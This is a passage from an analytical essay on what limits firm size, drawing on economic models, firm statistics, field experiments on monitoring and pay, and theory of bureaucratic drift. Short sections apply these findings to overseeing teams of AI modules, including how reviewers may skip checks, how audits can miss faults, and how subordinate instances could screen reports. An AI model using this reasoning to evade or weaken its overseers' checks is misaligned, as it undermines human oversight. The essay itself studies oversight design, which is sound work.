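In the model, a café that headquarters owns but cannot attend to adds nothing to its manager's bargain with headquarters. This rules out selective intervention, in which headquarters could leave such a café alone and keep at least the ordinary £1 for each extra hour. If selective intervention is possible, the condition becomes λ > 1 + (*N*/*K*) × α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1). The table compares the two conditions for 100 cafés and an α of 0.1.

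| Cafés headquarters can attend to | λ needed in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model | λ needed if it can leave the others alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 2.0 |

Most of the penalty for limited attention comes from assuming that headquarters cannot leave a café unsupervised. That assumption is less plausible if the modules share the owner's aims, so the model probably understates how large a firm of aligned copies could grow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* as well, because it can read more text at once and look up what it needs. The models of delay are a reason for some caution, since a headquarters that can read more does not necessarily read everything in time.

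The model does not include copies, and its managers still bargain for their own pay. It predicts larger firms when knowledge can be transferred and the gain from coordination is large enough. If the managers were copies with the owner's aims, they would work equally hard whoever owned the cafés, and α would no longer matter. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list some forces that could keep decisions local: rare situations with little data to learn from, slow signals, and contracts between machines that still cannot cover every event, partly because the machines create new ones. They expect these cases to become a smaller share of the economy. They also warn that central ownership could weaken people's reasons to acquire skills, which would matter if headquarters still needed to collect new local knowledge.

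### Cheaper markets

Coase compared the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of buying it outside, and AI could reduce both. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues focus on the cost of buying outside. AI agents might very cheaply learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side has kept them. Shahidi and colleagues expect large changes in what firms make and what they buy, but do not flatly predict that firms will shrink. They also expect new costs, such as market congestion from automated offers.

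AI agents could make firms larger or smaller, as the example of a bakery shows. Organising its own deliveries costs the bakery £2 for the first and £1 more for each one after that, while arranging a delivery with a haulier always costs £5. It therefore makes four deliveries itself and uses hauliers for the rest. If AI agents halve only the cost of using hauliers, the bakery makes one delivery itself. If they halve only the cost of organising its own deliveries, it makes nine. If they halve both, it still makes four.

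In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict smaller firms only in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law, medicine and software. They accept that AI could reduce Williamson's control loss and let managers supervise more people, and they expect large firms to grow larger in stable fields such as logistics. They argue that in fast-changing fields, a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across hundreds of clients, while a large firm has to pay that cost separately in every field it covers.

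Klein and Wieczorek's other argument is that a shared standard reduces the number of links suppliers need. Linking 100 suppliers pair by pair takes 4,950 custom links, but connecting them all to one standard takes only 100. The work must still be checked, and for a task that involves *k* suppliers they write the cost of checking as *bk*^γ + *dqk*², where *b* and *d* are constants. The first term covers checks that can be reused from task to task, so γ is below 1. The second covers checks that the suppliers' results are consistent, and *q* measures how tightly those results depend on one another. If *b* and *d* are 1, γ is ½ and *q* is ¼, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the first term from 2 to 4 and the second from 4 to 64. When *q* is large, the network of small suppliers loses its advantage, and Klein and Wieczorek expect work to move back to the centre.

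Nobody has tested these predictions against data on firms, and Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents in businesses. Their main argument for small firms is that a specialist can keep up with changes at lower cost, but copying weakens this argument. Once one module has learned a new tax rule, a developer can easily give the same notes or training to every other module, so a large system can spread the cost of learning the rule over its own divisions. The specialist keeps an advantage if it sees unusual cases from many clients that no single firm would meet. The shared standard favours neither side, because a developer can use it to connect the modules of one system as easily as separate companies can use it to trade.

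## Statistics on large firms

Data on firms should show the limit to growth that the theories try to explain. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2002) reports that no American business had more than one million employees or more than ten levels of management. In 1998 the retailer Wal-Mart was the largest, with 910,000 employees, and General Motors was the largest manufacturer, with 594,000.

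### How large firms have become

Walmart passed a million employees within two years of that count. At the start of 2025 it employed about 2.1 million people, 1.6 million of them in the United States, and Amazon employed over 1.5 million. The telephone company AT&T already had about a million employees in 1983, before an antitrust settlement split off its regional companies in January 1984. But Walmart's American staff are still only about 1% of the country's workers, so the American economy is far from being one big firm.

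Both companies do work that divides easily. Walmart has more than 10,000 stores, and a store in Ohio can restock its shelves regardless of what a store in Texas is doing. In the models of delay, a centre can own any number of units as long as it makes few joint decisions for them. Walmart's size is therefore weak evidence about whether two million people could work together on one aircraft.

Studies disagree about large firms' share of the economy. *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006) collects older work on American manufacturing, in which one measure of concentration rose only from 35% in 1947 to 37% in 1982. Employment at large manufacturers fell from 16 million in 1979 to 11 million in 1994, while total private employment grew from 99 million to 123 million.

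*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics on corporations in every industry. The largest 1% held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and hold about 97% now. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and faster in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. This explains part of the disagreement with the older studies, which covered only manufacturing and most of which found little change there after the early 1960s.

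Industries that became more concentrated also tended to grow faster and to invest more in research and information technology. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann conclude that economies of scale have become stronger. Their figures do not show that firms can grow without limit. The United States has several million corporations, so the top 0.1% contains several thousand firms, each of which may have its own limit. Assets also differ from staff as a measure of size, since a company that replaces clerks with software can own more while having fewer people to coordinate.

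Firms have also changed how much of their production they do themselves. *Chandler in a Larger Frame* (Langlois, 2003) describes American industry as moving from many small producers to large firms that made their own parts and ran their own distribution, and then partly back again. Transport and communication became cheaper throughout, so cheaper communication alone cannot explain both changes. Langlois points to what suppliers were able to do. Henry Ford made his own parts because he was still inventing the methods for mass-producing them and could not yet teach those methods to suppliers. Later, common standards let specialist companies make the parts of a personal computer separately.

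Langlois also thinks that large American firms faced unusually weak competition after the Second World War, which had devastated Japanese and European industry. If so, some of them grew large because their rivals were too weak to exploit their inefficiency. His account is compatible with rising concentration, because a firm can dominate its own line of business while buying more of what it needs from other firms.

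### A test of four bureaucratic costs

Canbäck tried to measure the problems that Williamson thought limited the size of firms. He used 1998 data on 784 American manufacturing companies with annual sales above $500 million. Companies don't record alienation or distorted messages in their accounts, so he needed a stand-in for each problem.

He used labour cost per employee as a proxy for alienation, on the theory that a large firm must pay more to make up for unsatisfying work. His proxies for managers' insulation from outside pressure were the company's age and the number of years its officers had worked there. His proxy for weak incentives was research spending as a share of sales, because large firms have particular trouble rewarding individual researchers. He used the number of management levels as a proxy for distorted communication.

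He then estimated how each factor related to growth over five years and to profitability, which he defined as the return on shareholders' money minus the cost of that money. The figures below are standardised, so a value of −0.61 means that a firm one standard deviation higher on that factor grew 0.61 standard deviations more slowly, other factors being equal.

| Cost | Stand-in | Firms with data | Link with growth | Link with profitability |
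|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Labour cost per employee | 146 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Insulated managers | Company age; officers' years of service | 638; 163 | −0.61 (significant) | −0.46 |
| Weak incentives | Research spending / sales | 489 | −0.06 | −0.37 (significant) |
| Distorted communication | Management levels | 386 | +0.09 | −0.16 |

Only two of the eight links are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Canbäck and colleagues counted three of the four costs as confirmed after removing the weaker links from the model and accepting a 10% level for some of the rest. They called the result for the fourth, communication, inconclusive. A shorter version of the study, *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, by Canbäck, Samouel and Price, reported that result as confirmed, using a simpler model that combined all four costs into one factor.

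The main weakness is the proxies. Old companies may grow slowly because they are in mature industries, whatever their managers are like. Research spending reduces this year's profit, but the resulting products arrive years later, so heavy research can make a firm look unprofitable even if it pays its researchers perfectly. Canbäck asked whether this proxy captured incentives or only research spending. He also left out differences between industries, which he expected to be small.

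One of the links changed sign as Canbäck built up the model. In an early version, insulated managers were associated with higher profitability (+0.26). He reasoned that old companies tend to be profitable because most unprofitable companies of the same age have disappeared, so he let age raise profitability directly. After he also added economies of scale and other factors, the link became −0.46. His correction is sensible, but a result that depends on it this much is weak evidence.

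The number of management levels is the study's closest measure of Williamson's control loss, and it showed no clear effect. This does not prove that messages pass through the levels undistorted, because the number of levels rises so closely with staff numbers that the data can hardly separate the effect of more levels from the effect of size. Canbäck also doubted that information is distorted more inside a firm than when it travels a similar distance through a market.

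### Costs that cancel out

Canbäck found little overall relation between a firm's size and its performance, which he explained by economies of scale offsetting the costs of bureaucracy. He measured economies of scale from fixed costs such as administration, research and equipment. The link between economies of scale and profitability was +0.48, about as strong as the negative link for any of the bureaucratic costs. Firms could also reduce the harm from bureaucracy by organising into divisions and staying close to their core business.

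Suppose a biscuit maker with one factory spends 12p per packet on overheads and 4p on coordination. With four factories it spends 6p on overheads, because they share a head office, and 10p on coordination. The total is 16p either way, so someone who saw only the total would conclude that size made no difference, although coordination had become two and a half times as expensive.

Canbäck estimated that large firms would grow around four percentage points a year faster if they could keep their economies of scale without the bureaucratic costs. The 100 largest firms would then have been worth about $5.4 trillion instead of $4.8 trillion. He called the figure crude, and it assumes that the doubtful proxies are accurate. But if economies of scale could be similarly separated from coordination costs in a very large AI, a developer who removed only some of those costs could still change the best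 size a great deal.

If unit costs stay flat as firms grow, economies and diseconomies of scale may both be large and cancel out, or both may be small or absent. Company totals are not enough to tell which. Canbäck and colleagues report that the economist Joe Bain studied twenty industries and found that firms with several plants typically had unit costs only 1–2% lower than firms with one plant of efficient size.

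### Pay and research in small and large firms

Research is a good place to look for agency costs because an employer can seldom tell how hard an engineer is thinking. In *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D*, Zenger (1994) collected data from 912 current and former engineers of two large high-technology companies. Small firms tied pay more closely to performance than large firms did, and they attracted and kept engineers of higher ability, who worked harder.

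Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, argue that when an employer sees only a team's joint output, it is easier to write a good contract for a small team. Suppose luck moves each worker's weekly output by about £100, and one idle worker reduces the team's output by £100. In a team of four, luck moves total output by about £200, so the idle worker's £100 is half a typical random swing. In a team of 100, the typical swing is about £1,000, which makes the missing £100 hard to detect. Rasmusen and Zenger found the same pattern in data from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey.

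Small firms may also hire different people. In *The Small Firm Effect and the Entrepreneurial Spawning of Scientists and Engineers*, Elfenbein, Hamilton and Zenger (2010) found that small firms attract people who already value autonomy, and such people might work hard anywhere. Everyone in Zenger's sample had worked for one of two large companies, so his results may not hold for engineers who never joined one.

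The newsletter article *Big firms have different incentives* describes work by Akcigit and Kerr (2018), who found that larger firms devote more of their research to better ways of making things and less to new products. This difference could arise without any bureaucracy, because a method that cuts costs by 1% saves £10 million for a firm that spends £1 billion on production, but only £100,000 for one that spends £10 million. Counting patents or new products would understate the larger firm's innovation if many of its improvements stay inside its factories.

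### What happens when firms combine

Following the same firms over time removes some of these problems. *Effects of Corporate Diversification on Productivity* (Antoinette Schoar, 2002) used American census records of individual manufacturing plants. At any one time, plants owned by diversified companies were about 7% more productive than similar plants owned by single-business companies. But when a company diversified, its overall productivity fell. The plants it bought became about 3% more productive, while the plants it already owned became about 2% less productive.

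Companies lost overall because most owned many more old plants than purchased ones. With those two figures, a company loses overall whenever purchased plants are less than 40% of the total. Schoar suggested that managers had turned their attention to the new businesses and neglected the old ones. If the managers simply had too little time, the loss was an information cost.

*Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) compared companies that a conglomerate had bought with companies whose sale to a conglomerate had fallen through. Both groups had attracted a buyer, so they should have been more alike than bought and unbought companies in general. After the merger, the bought companies produced fewer and less original patents than the others. Most of the decline came from inventors who stayed and produced less, and little from inventors who left.

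The decline was larger where the conglomerate moved money between its divisions more actively. This fits both Williamson's argument about interference by head office and the theory of influence costs. Buyers shifted some research into alliances and joint ventures with other companies, perhaps because they knew it went better there. Seru's comparison is the best evidence here that common ownership itself can do harm, but it covers only research in firms that merged, and a merger changes much besides size.

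### Why size does not measure coordination

Schoar's two results point in opposite directions because companies choose what to buy and how large to become. Suppose two retail chains each lose £*q*²/2 million a year to coordination when they have *q* shops. Before that loss, the better-managed chain earns £4 million a year per shop and the other earns £2 million. Each does best by opening shops until another would add no profit, so the better-managed chain opens four and the other opens two. After the coordination loss, the larger chain makes £2 million per shop and the smaller one makes £1 million.

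A statistician comparing the two chains would find that larger chains are more profitable, but the comparison would not reveal that coordination costs strongly limit size. If the small chain copied the large one and opened four shops, it would earn £8 million before coordination costs and spend all of it on them.

Leaving out failed firms also distorts the statistics. Canbäck's sample excluded companies that ceased to exist during or just after 1998, and any that had shrunk below $500 million in sales. A large firm that failed because of its bureaucracy would therefore be missing. The firms that remain can also be large through luck. Suppose 1,024 companies of equal size each double or halve every year on a coin toss. After ten years, on average, one will have doubled every time and be 1,024 times its original size, even though size had no effect on costs. Canbäck and colleagues note that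 simulations of growth by chance produce patterns of firm size close to the real ones.

Factors other than coordination problems can limit a firm's size. AT&T shrank because of a court settlement. A company that already makes most of a country's lorries may have no more customers to win, however well it runs its factories. No firm has fifty million staff, but this does not prove that such a firm would be badly coordinated. Walmart's growth is likewise not proof that coordination has become easy.

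### What to hold fixed for AI

Records of AI systems in use could mislead in the same way. Developers will probably use large teams of modules on tasks that split easily, and they are likely to abandon runs that go badly. Someone who studied only the finished projects might find that teams of a thousand do better than teams of ten and wrongly conclude that adding modules helps.

A developer can remove most of these problems. Zenger could not place the same engineer in a small firm and a large one at once, but a developer can run copies of one model in teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, assign tasks to the teams at random, and count every failure. Each team also has to get the same total computation, because otherwise a team of 1,000 might do better only by using a thousand times as much as a single copy.

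Holding these things fixed would show whether size causes losses, but not why. To learn why, the developer would have to vary information and goals separately. Some teams could read the full record of the work, and others only summaries. Within each group, some modules would have learned from rewards for the joint result, and others from rewards for their own sub-task. If the losses disappear when modules share a goal, they came from agency problems, but if they shrink only when modules can read more, they came from limited information.

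The tasks should also differ in how much their parts depend on one another. A thousand separate web pages are largely independent, like Walmart's stores, but the parts of an operating system have to work together. A team that handles the web pages well may still fail at the operating system, so a single figure for the largest workable AI would mean little without a description of its task.

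## Field experiments on monitoring, pay and delegation

Economists cannot randomly assign workers to firms of different sizes, as a developer could with copies of a model, so they have changed how an existing organisation pays, monitors or delegates to its staff and measured the result. These experiments give better evidence of cause and effect than company accounts do. But they change one layer of an organisation and leave its size alone, so they measure individual costs that might limit growth, not the limit itself. Some of the results also depend on the subjects being people with wages, careers and free time.

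### Paying for something easy to count

Between 1994 and 1995, Safelite, an American company that replaces windscreens, switched its installers from hourly pay to pay per windscreen. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44% and that profits rose too. About half of the gain came from the same people working faster. Much of the rest came from a change in who worked there, because fast installers now had more reason to join and stay. In an earlier version, Lazear (1996) estimated the gain at 20–36%, depending on what he held constant, and found that installers received about half of the increase in their own productivity as higher wages.

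Lazear had no randomly chosen comparison group, so other changes at Safelite in those months may have contributed. Counting output also works unusually well for windscreens, because a badly fitted one leaks and the customer complains. Safelite made the installer redo the job unpaid, so it could reward speed without encouraging much carelessness, which is the danger in multitask theory.

Only half of Lazear's result has a clear counterpart among the modules of an AI system. Training a model on a better measure of results may improve its performance, but offering a higher reward cannot attract more capable copies.

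*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied an employer that could hardly observe its staff. Seva Mandir, a non-profit, runs one-teacher schools in remote villages of Rajasthan, India, which close when the teacher stays away. In August 2003, unannounced visitors found 44% of the teachers absent.

Seva Mandir then gave the teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools a camera with a date and time stamp they could not alter. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the day counted if the pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work and 50 rupees for each further day, so a teacher who worked 20 days earned 1,000 rupees. Teachers at 56 comparison schools earned 1,000 rupees no matter how many days they worked.

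Over the next two and a half years, teacher absence averaged 21% in the camera schools and 42% in the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Teachers who were present when a visitor called were just as likely to be teaching in both groups, so those in the camera schools had not offset the extra days by doing less in class. In 1,337 cases where Duflo and colleagues could compare the photographs with a surprise visit, they found only 54 in which the teacher had posed for both pictures and been absent in between. Four years after the start, teacher attendance was still 72% in the camera schools, against 61% elsewhere.

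Seva Mandir introduced the cameras and the bonus together, so the experiment alone cannot separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the money. The pay rule provides some evidence, however. A teacher who has worked only five days with five left in the month can reach ten at most, so she earns 500 rupees whether or not she comes in again, though the camera still records her. Teachers in that position came in more often once a new month began and each day counted towards the bonus again, while teachers who had already passed ten days showed no such increase.

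Duflo and colleagues also modeled each teacher's daily choice of whether to work. With the bonus set to zero, their preferred version predicted 12.9 days of work a month, the same as the comparison teachers actually worked, which suggests that the cameras had no effect of their own. That conclusion depends on the choice of model, since the simplest version predicted only 1.3 days. The preferred versions later forecast attendance under a new pay scale reasonably well, which is somewhat reassuring.

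If the bonus rather than the monitoring raised attendance, a complete record of a module's steps may change nothing by itself. Recording the steps is easy for a developer, but the record matters once the developer trains on it or the coordinating instance uses it to reject a result. A developer may also find no action as useful to reward as attendance. Coming to school was the hard part of the job, and a teacher who had made the journey had little to gain by not teaching. A module rewarded for opening a file has not done most of the work of understanding it.

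### Checkers who need checking

Employers often have to rely on someone else to monitor for them. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road, typically with about $8,800 of public money, more than a village's usual yearly budget. Government auditors normally inspected about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for officials in randomly chosen subdistricts to learn, before building began, that auditors would certainly inspect their projects.

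After the roads were finished, engineers dug sample holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village reported spending, and called the difference missing expenditure. Some material always blows off a lorry or sinks into the ground, so he built four short test roads to measure how much is lost without theft.

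He also tried monitoring by the villagers. In some villages he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others he added an anonymous comment form. Either the schools or the neighbourhood heads, who were connected to the village government, handed out the invitations and forms.

| What Olken added | Missing share without it | Missing share with it |
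|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms, through neighbourhood heads | 25.2% | 27.8% |
| Invitations and comment forms, through schools | 25.2% | 17.9% |

The first comparison is the most secure, though not beyond doubt. Under one adjustment for differences between areas, the estimated effect of audits for roads alone shrinks to 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Olken included culverts, walls and other works as well, the effect stayed near nine points under every adjustment. The drop for forms distributed through schools is of borderline statistical significance.

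The threat of the audit seems to have mattered more than the visit, since villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit. People can respond to an inspection they have only heard about, but a module with fixed weights will do so only if its instructions mention the inspection or it has been trained to expect one.

Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were in the paperwork, such as a badly kept ledger or a tender without written bids, and they rarely had proof of theft. Their findings were still informative, since villages with better paperwork also had less money missing. But the auditors were better at noticing missing receipts than missing gravel, and engineers had to dig holes to measure the gravel. A reviewing module that reads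 another module's report is in the auditors' position, while one that runs the program is closer to the engineers'.

Relatives of the project head were also 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on audited roads, where the average for all households was 30%. Olken thought officials were probably replacing theft with favouritism, which the auditors did not check, though project heads may simply have hired relatives because they trusted them.

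Each audit still saved more than it cost, reducing theft by about $468 for about $366, including villagers' time at meetings. Olken suspected that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might bring most of the benefit for much less money. At the usual audit rate of 4%, over a quarter of the spending was unexplained, so a developer should not assume that random checks on a few results will keep modules honest. Whether they do depends on whether the check can recognise a fault and on what happens afterwards.

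Invitations cut missing wages from about 37% to 18% but had no effect on missing materials, which were most of the cost. The reason may not carry over to AI systems. A labourer who had gone unpaid stood to gain by speaking up, while better gravel would benefit everyone a little. Villagers' suspicions tracked the overpricing of materials better than the missing wages, so they did not lack information. Their monitoring failed because their own interests differed from the project's. A module whose goal was the success of the whole job would have as much reason to report missing gravel as missing wages.

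The comment forms reduced missing expenditure only when they bypassed the neighbourhood heads. Forms that the heads gave out came back with more favourable opinions, although the roads in those villages had more money missing. In a system of modules, a coordinating instance has the same weakness if it gets reports on a sub-team only from the instance leading it. It needs some reports that the leading instance cannot select.

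Adding monitors does not necessarily increase monitoring, either. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's data in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' monitoring had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. They argue that people leave the job to the auditors when they expect an audit. Reviewing modules might also leave the job to a later check if their instructions mentioned one, though the Indonesian data cannot show that they would.

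Olken's experiment was also short. Over several years, he warned, officials might get to know the auditors well enough to bribe them.

In Punjab, Pakistan, procurement officers buy supplies such as stationery for government offices, and government accountants have to approve the spending. Some accountants tended to hold approvals back until the end of the financial year. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 officers in 26 districts that tested two changes. The first moved authority from the accountants to the officers, partly by giving officers cash for small purchases and limiting the documents that accountants could demand. The second gave officers bonuses for good value.

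Extra freedom alone cut the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The saving was larger where the accountant delayed approvals. Bonuses had little effect on average and lowered prices only where the accountant did not cause delays. A likely reason is that suppliers charge more when they expect to wait months for payment, and a bonus to the officer does not change that.

So stronger rewards for a module may achieve little if its work sits in a queue for approval. The remedy depends on why the queue exists. If a coordinating instance has too many requests to read, the problem is one of information, and requiring fewer approvals or adding reviewers would reduce it. If an overseer delays because it benefits privately from the delay, the problem is a difference in goals. The Punjab results show that delay mattered but don't fully settle which kind it was.

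These procurement results are also a poor guide to removing safety checks. Pens and paper are easy to compare on price and quality, and one bad purchase costs little. A 9% average saving would not justify letting AI agents run commands without approval if the approval exists to prevent a rare disaster. The case for giving agents freedom is strongest where mistakes do little harm and show up soon.

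### Computers that moved decisions

None of these experiments changed an organisation's boundaries. Two bodies of work on technology come closer, but neither is a randomised experiment, and the firms chose which technology to install.

American long-distance lorries belong either to haulage companies or to their drivers. A driver who owns the lorry pays for its wear and so has reason to drive it gently. But an owner can also haggle over each load or look for a better one. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies began fitting on-board computers that recorded how a lorry was driven. Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* found that drivers owned fewer of the lorries as the computers spread, particularly on long hauls. An earlier version (2000) also found that drivers who did not own their lorries drove better with the computers than without.

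This is what Grossman and Hart's theory would predict. In that theory, ownership matters because a contract cannot specify careful effort. Once the company can see how a driver treats the engine, it can pay for careful driving directly and has less need to let the driver own the vehicle. With better measurement, people who would otherwise have run one-person businesses therefore became employees. A developer's complete log of each module's steps provides the same kind of monitoring in more detail, and to that extent it favours doing work inside one large system over buying it from independent ones.

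Some of these computers also helped dispatchers find lorries and send them where they were needed. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, by Baker and Hubbard, examines whether companies with goods to move used their own fleets or hired a carrier. Between 1987 and 1997, the features that improved drivers' incentives shifted work towards companies' own fleets, while the features that improved the use of lorries shifted it towards hired carriers. One plausible reason for the shift to carriers is that a carrier with many customers can more easily find a load for the return trip. The same computer could therefore make a company with goods to move larger or smaller, depending on which of the computer's functions mattered more.

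Companies that were already planning to hire drivers may have been the most likely to buy the computers, so the figures may overstate the computers' effect. The direction of the effects is still relevant to AI, which could also make both supervision and buying from other firms cheaper.

Technology also moves decisions up and down inside a firm. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) builds on Garicano's model of hierarchy, in which workers pass rare problems up to managers. Suppose each worker meets 100 problems a day, solves 80 and passes 20 to a manager who can deal with 100, so the manager can supervise five workers. If design software lets workers solve 90, the manager can supervise ten, and the workers make more of the decisions. If instead a data network halves the time the manager spends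 on each problem, the manager can deal with 200. The firm may then find it cheaper to train workers to solve only 60 and pass up 40. The manager still supervises five workers, but they make fewer of the decisions.

Data on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries fit this pattern. Bloom and colleagues found that planning software for plant managers and design software for production workers were associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control, while data networks were associated with less autonomy for both groups. Managers who like to be in charge might buy networks for that reason. The researchers therefore also used differences between countries in telephone and data costs caused by national regulation, and reached the same result. They could not assign the technologies at random, and countries with cheap telecommunications may differ in other ways.

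For a developer, this suggests that better access to information and faster messaging would have different effects. Search tools and direct access to the project's files should let modules settle more questions themselves, so one coordinating instance can manage more modules. A faster message channel gives modules a reason to ask the coordinating instance instead, at least where it runs a larger model or holds context they lack. Its context window would then fill with their questions, even if every message arrived instantly.

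## Evidence on drift in government agencies

Government agencies provide evidence about delegation over longer periods than field experiments, which usually change one rule for a few months or years. Some agencies have carried out the same law for decades under politicians who wanted different things from it. Agencies also have no competitors to drive them out of business if they drift.

Political scientists call it bureaucratic drift when an agency's actions gradually move away from what those who set it up intended. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast set out the theory in 1987, treating Congress and the president as principals and the agency as their agent. Drift is different from idleness, since an inspectorate that visits every factory it should has still drifted if it enforces a stricter standard than the legislature wanted.

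*The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast), traces the losses from delegation to three conditions: the agent can act without the principal's informed consent, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal cannot reverse its decisions without some loss. Elected politicians have particular trouble reversing decisions because they usually have to agree with one another first.

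### A policy on a line

Suppose an agency regulates air pollution, and strictness runs from 0 (no limits) to 10 (the tightest limits possible). The majority in the House of Representatives wants 4, the majority in the Senate wants 7, and the president wants 6. Given two policies, each prefers the one closer to their own number. They compromise on a law that sets strictness at 5, but the agency's staff want 9.

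The agency can move policy to 7 and keep it there. Returning to 5 would take a new law, which the Senate will not pass because 7 is exactly what it wants. The agency would do worse by moving policy to 9, because the Senate would then prefer anything between 5 and 9. The House could propose a law setting policy just above 5, and both the Senate and the president would accept it.

An agency that wanted 2 could likewise move policy to 4, where the House would block any change. In this example the agency can hold any policy from 4 to 7, the whole range over which its overseers disagree. If all three wanted 5, the agency could not keep any other policy. A president who wanted 8 would widen the range to 8, unless two-thirds of both chambers would override the veto before policy got that far.

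The same reasoning applies when a law involves two issues, such as how strict the limits are and who pays for them. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, draw the preferred policies of the House, the Senate and the president as the corners of a triangle. The agency does best by choosing the point in the triangle closest to the policy it prefers.

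### Holding an agency to its law

Epstein and O'Halloran point out that Congress need not give an agency this much discretion. It can write narrow limits into the law and leave the courts to enforce them, as when it requires farm price supports to stay between 60% and 90% of a reference price. But an agency with narrow limits cannot make full use of its expertise or respond to new evidence. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore expect Congress to delegate most where the subject is complicated and the president shares its aims. Airline safety suits delegation, they argue, because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes and failures are easy to see. Congress writes tax law in detail because its members want to control who receives tax breaks.

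Politicians also need to find out what an agency is doing. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two methods in 1984: "police patrol" oversight, in which members of Congress look for misconduct themselves, and "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for affected people to complain. Fire alarms take less of politicians' time and effort, but they miss small deviations. Suppose an industry group wants strictness kept at 5 and can go to court to restore it, but a lawsuit is worth its cost only if the agency has moved more than one point. The agency can then set strictness at 6 without drawing a complaint, so a lack of complaints does not show that it has stayed at 5. Fire alarms also work only when someone has enough at stake to complain, which is why the villagers in Olken's experiment reduced missing wages but not missing gravel.

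Another remedy is to make agency decisions easier to reverse. Some American laws let either chamber of Congress cancel an agency's decision by itself, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1983. In the pollution example, the House would cancel anything above 5 and the Senate anything below it, so the agency could not move from 5.

| How the overseers can respond | Strictest policy the agency can keep |
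|---|---|
| Both chambers and the president must agree on a new law | 7 |
| A group that wants 5 can sue, but only a move of more than one point is worth the cost | 6 |
| The law allows only 4.5 to 5.5, and courts enforce it without cost | 5.5 |
| Either chamber alone can restore 5 | 5 |

The agency wants 9 in every row. Its room to drift depends on how its overseers can correct it.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that Congress also controls agencies through the procedures they must follow, for example by deciding who has to prove what. An American company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical was hazardous before regulating it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast reported that the agency had regulated none of the 50,000 chemicals in commerce under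 those provisions. (Congress rewrote the law in 2016.) Medicines and industrial chemicals differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that the burden of proof affects how much an agency regulates.

Administrative procedures do not always favour the groups that Congress meant to help. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Steven Balla studied a reform of the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays to doctors. The agency had to publish its proposals and invite comments, and it responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Balla noted that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways.

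### Principals whose aims change

A law can also lose its original purpose because the politicians change. Suppose after an election the House wants 8, the Senate 9 and the president 8. They can all agree to replace the limit of 5 with something stricter, ending the original compromise even if the agency has followed it exactly. Kenneth Shepsle called this coalitional drift and contrasted it with drift by the agency in 1992.

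Protecting a law against one kind of drift can expose it to the other. The politicians who agreed on a policy of 5 could give the agency's leaders long fixed terms and a secure budget, so that later politicians could not change its policy just by pressuring it. But an agency that can resist later politicians can also resist its founders when it moves policy to 7. Jonathan Macey was more hopeful, arguing in the 1992 article Shepsle was commenting on that a carefully designed agency can limit both kinds of drift, for instance if its structure gives lasting influence to the groups the original law favoured.

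The founders may not trust one another either. McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, describe an agency's procedures as an agreement among legislators and the president, each of whom would otherwise be tempted to push the agency away from what they agreed. A case study of air pollution law illustrates how hard it is to repair the agreement with a later law. In a commentary on the article, Horn and Shepsle stressed that the founders must also worry about later coalitions.

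Deadlines offer some protection against drift, because an agency that must finish its rules quickly will write them while the founders are still in power. MacDonald and McGrath study such deadlines in *A Race for the Regs*. A later government can still change the rules, but it has to follow the procedure for doing so.

### How far politicians can steer

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested whether American agencies respond to politicians. They tracked the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations and looked for changes after politicians made new appointments, changed budgets or used other tools of control. All seven responded. Appointments, a power the president and the Senate share, had the most influence, ahead of budgets, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganisations.

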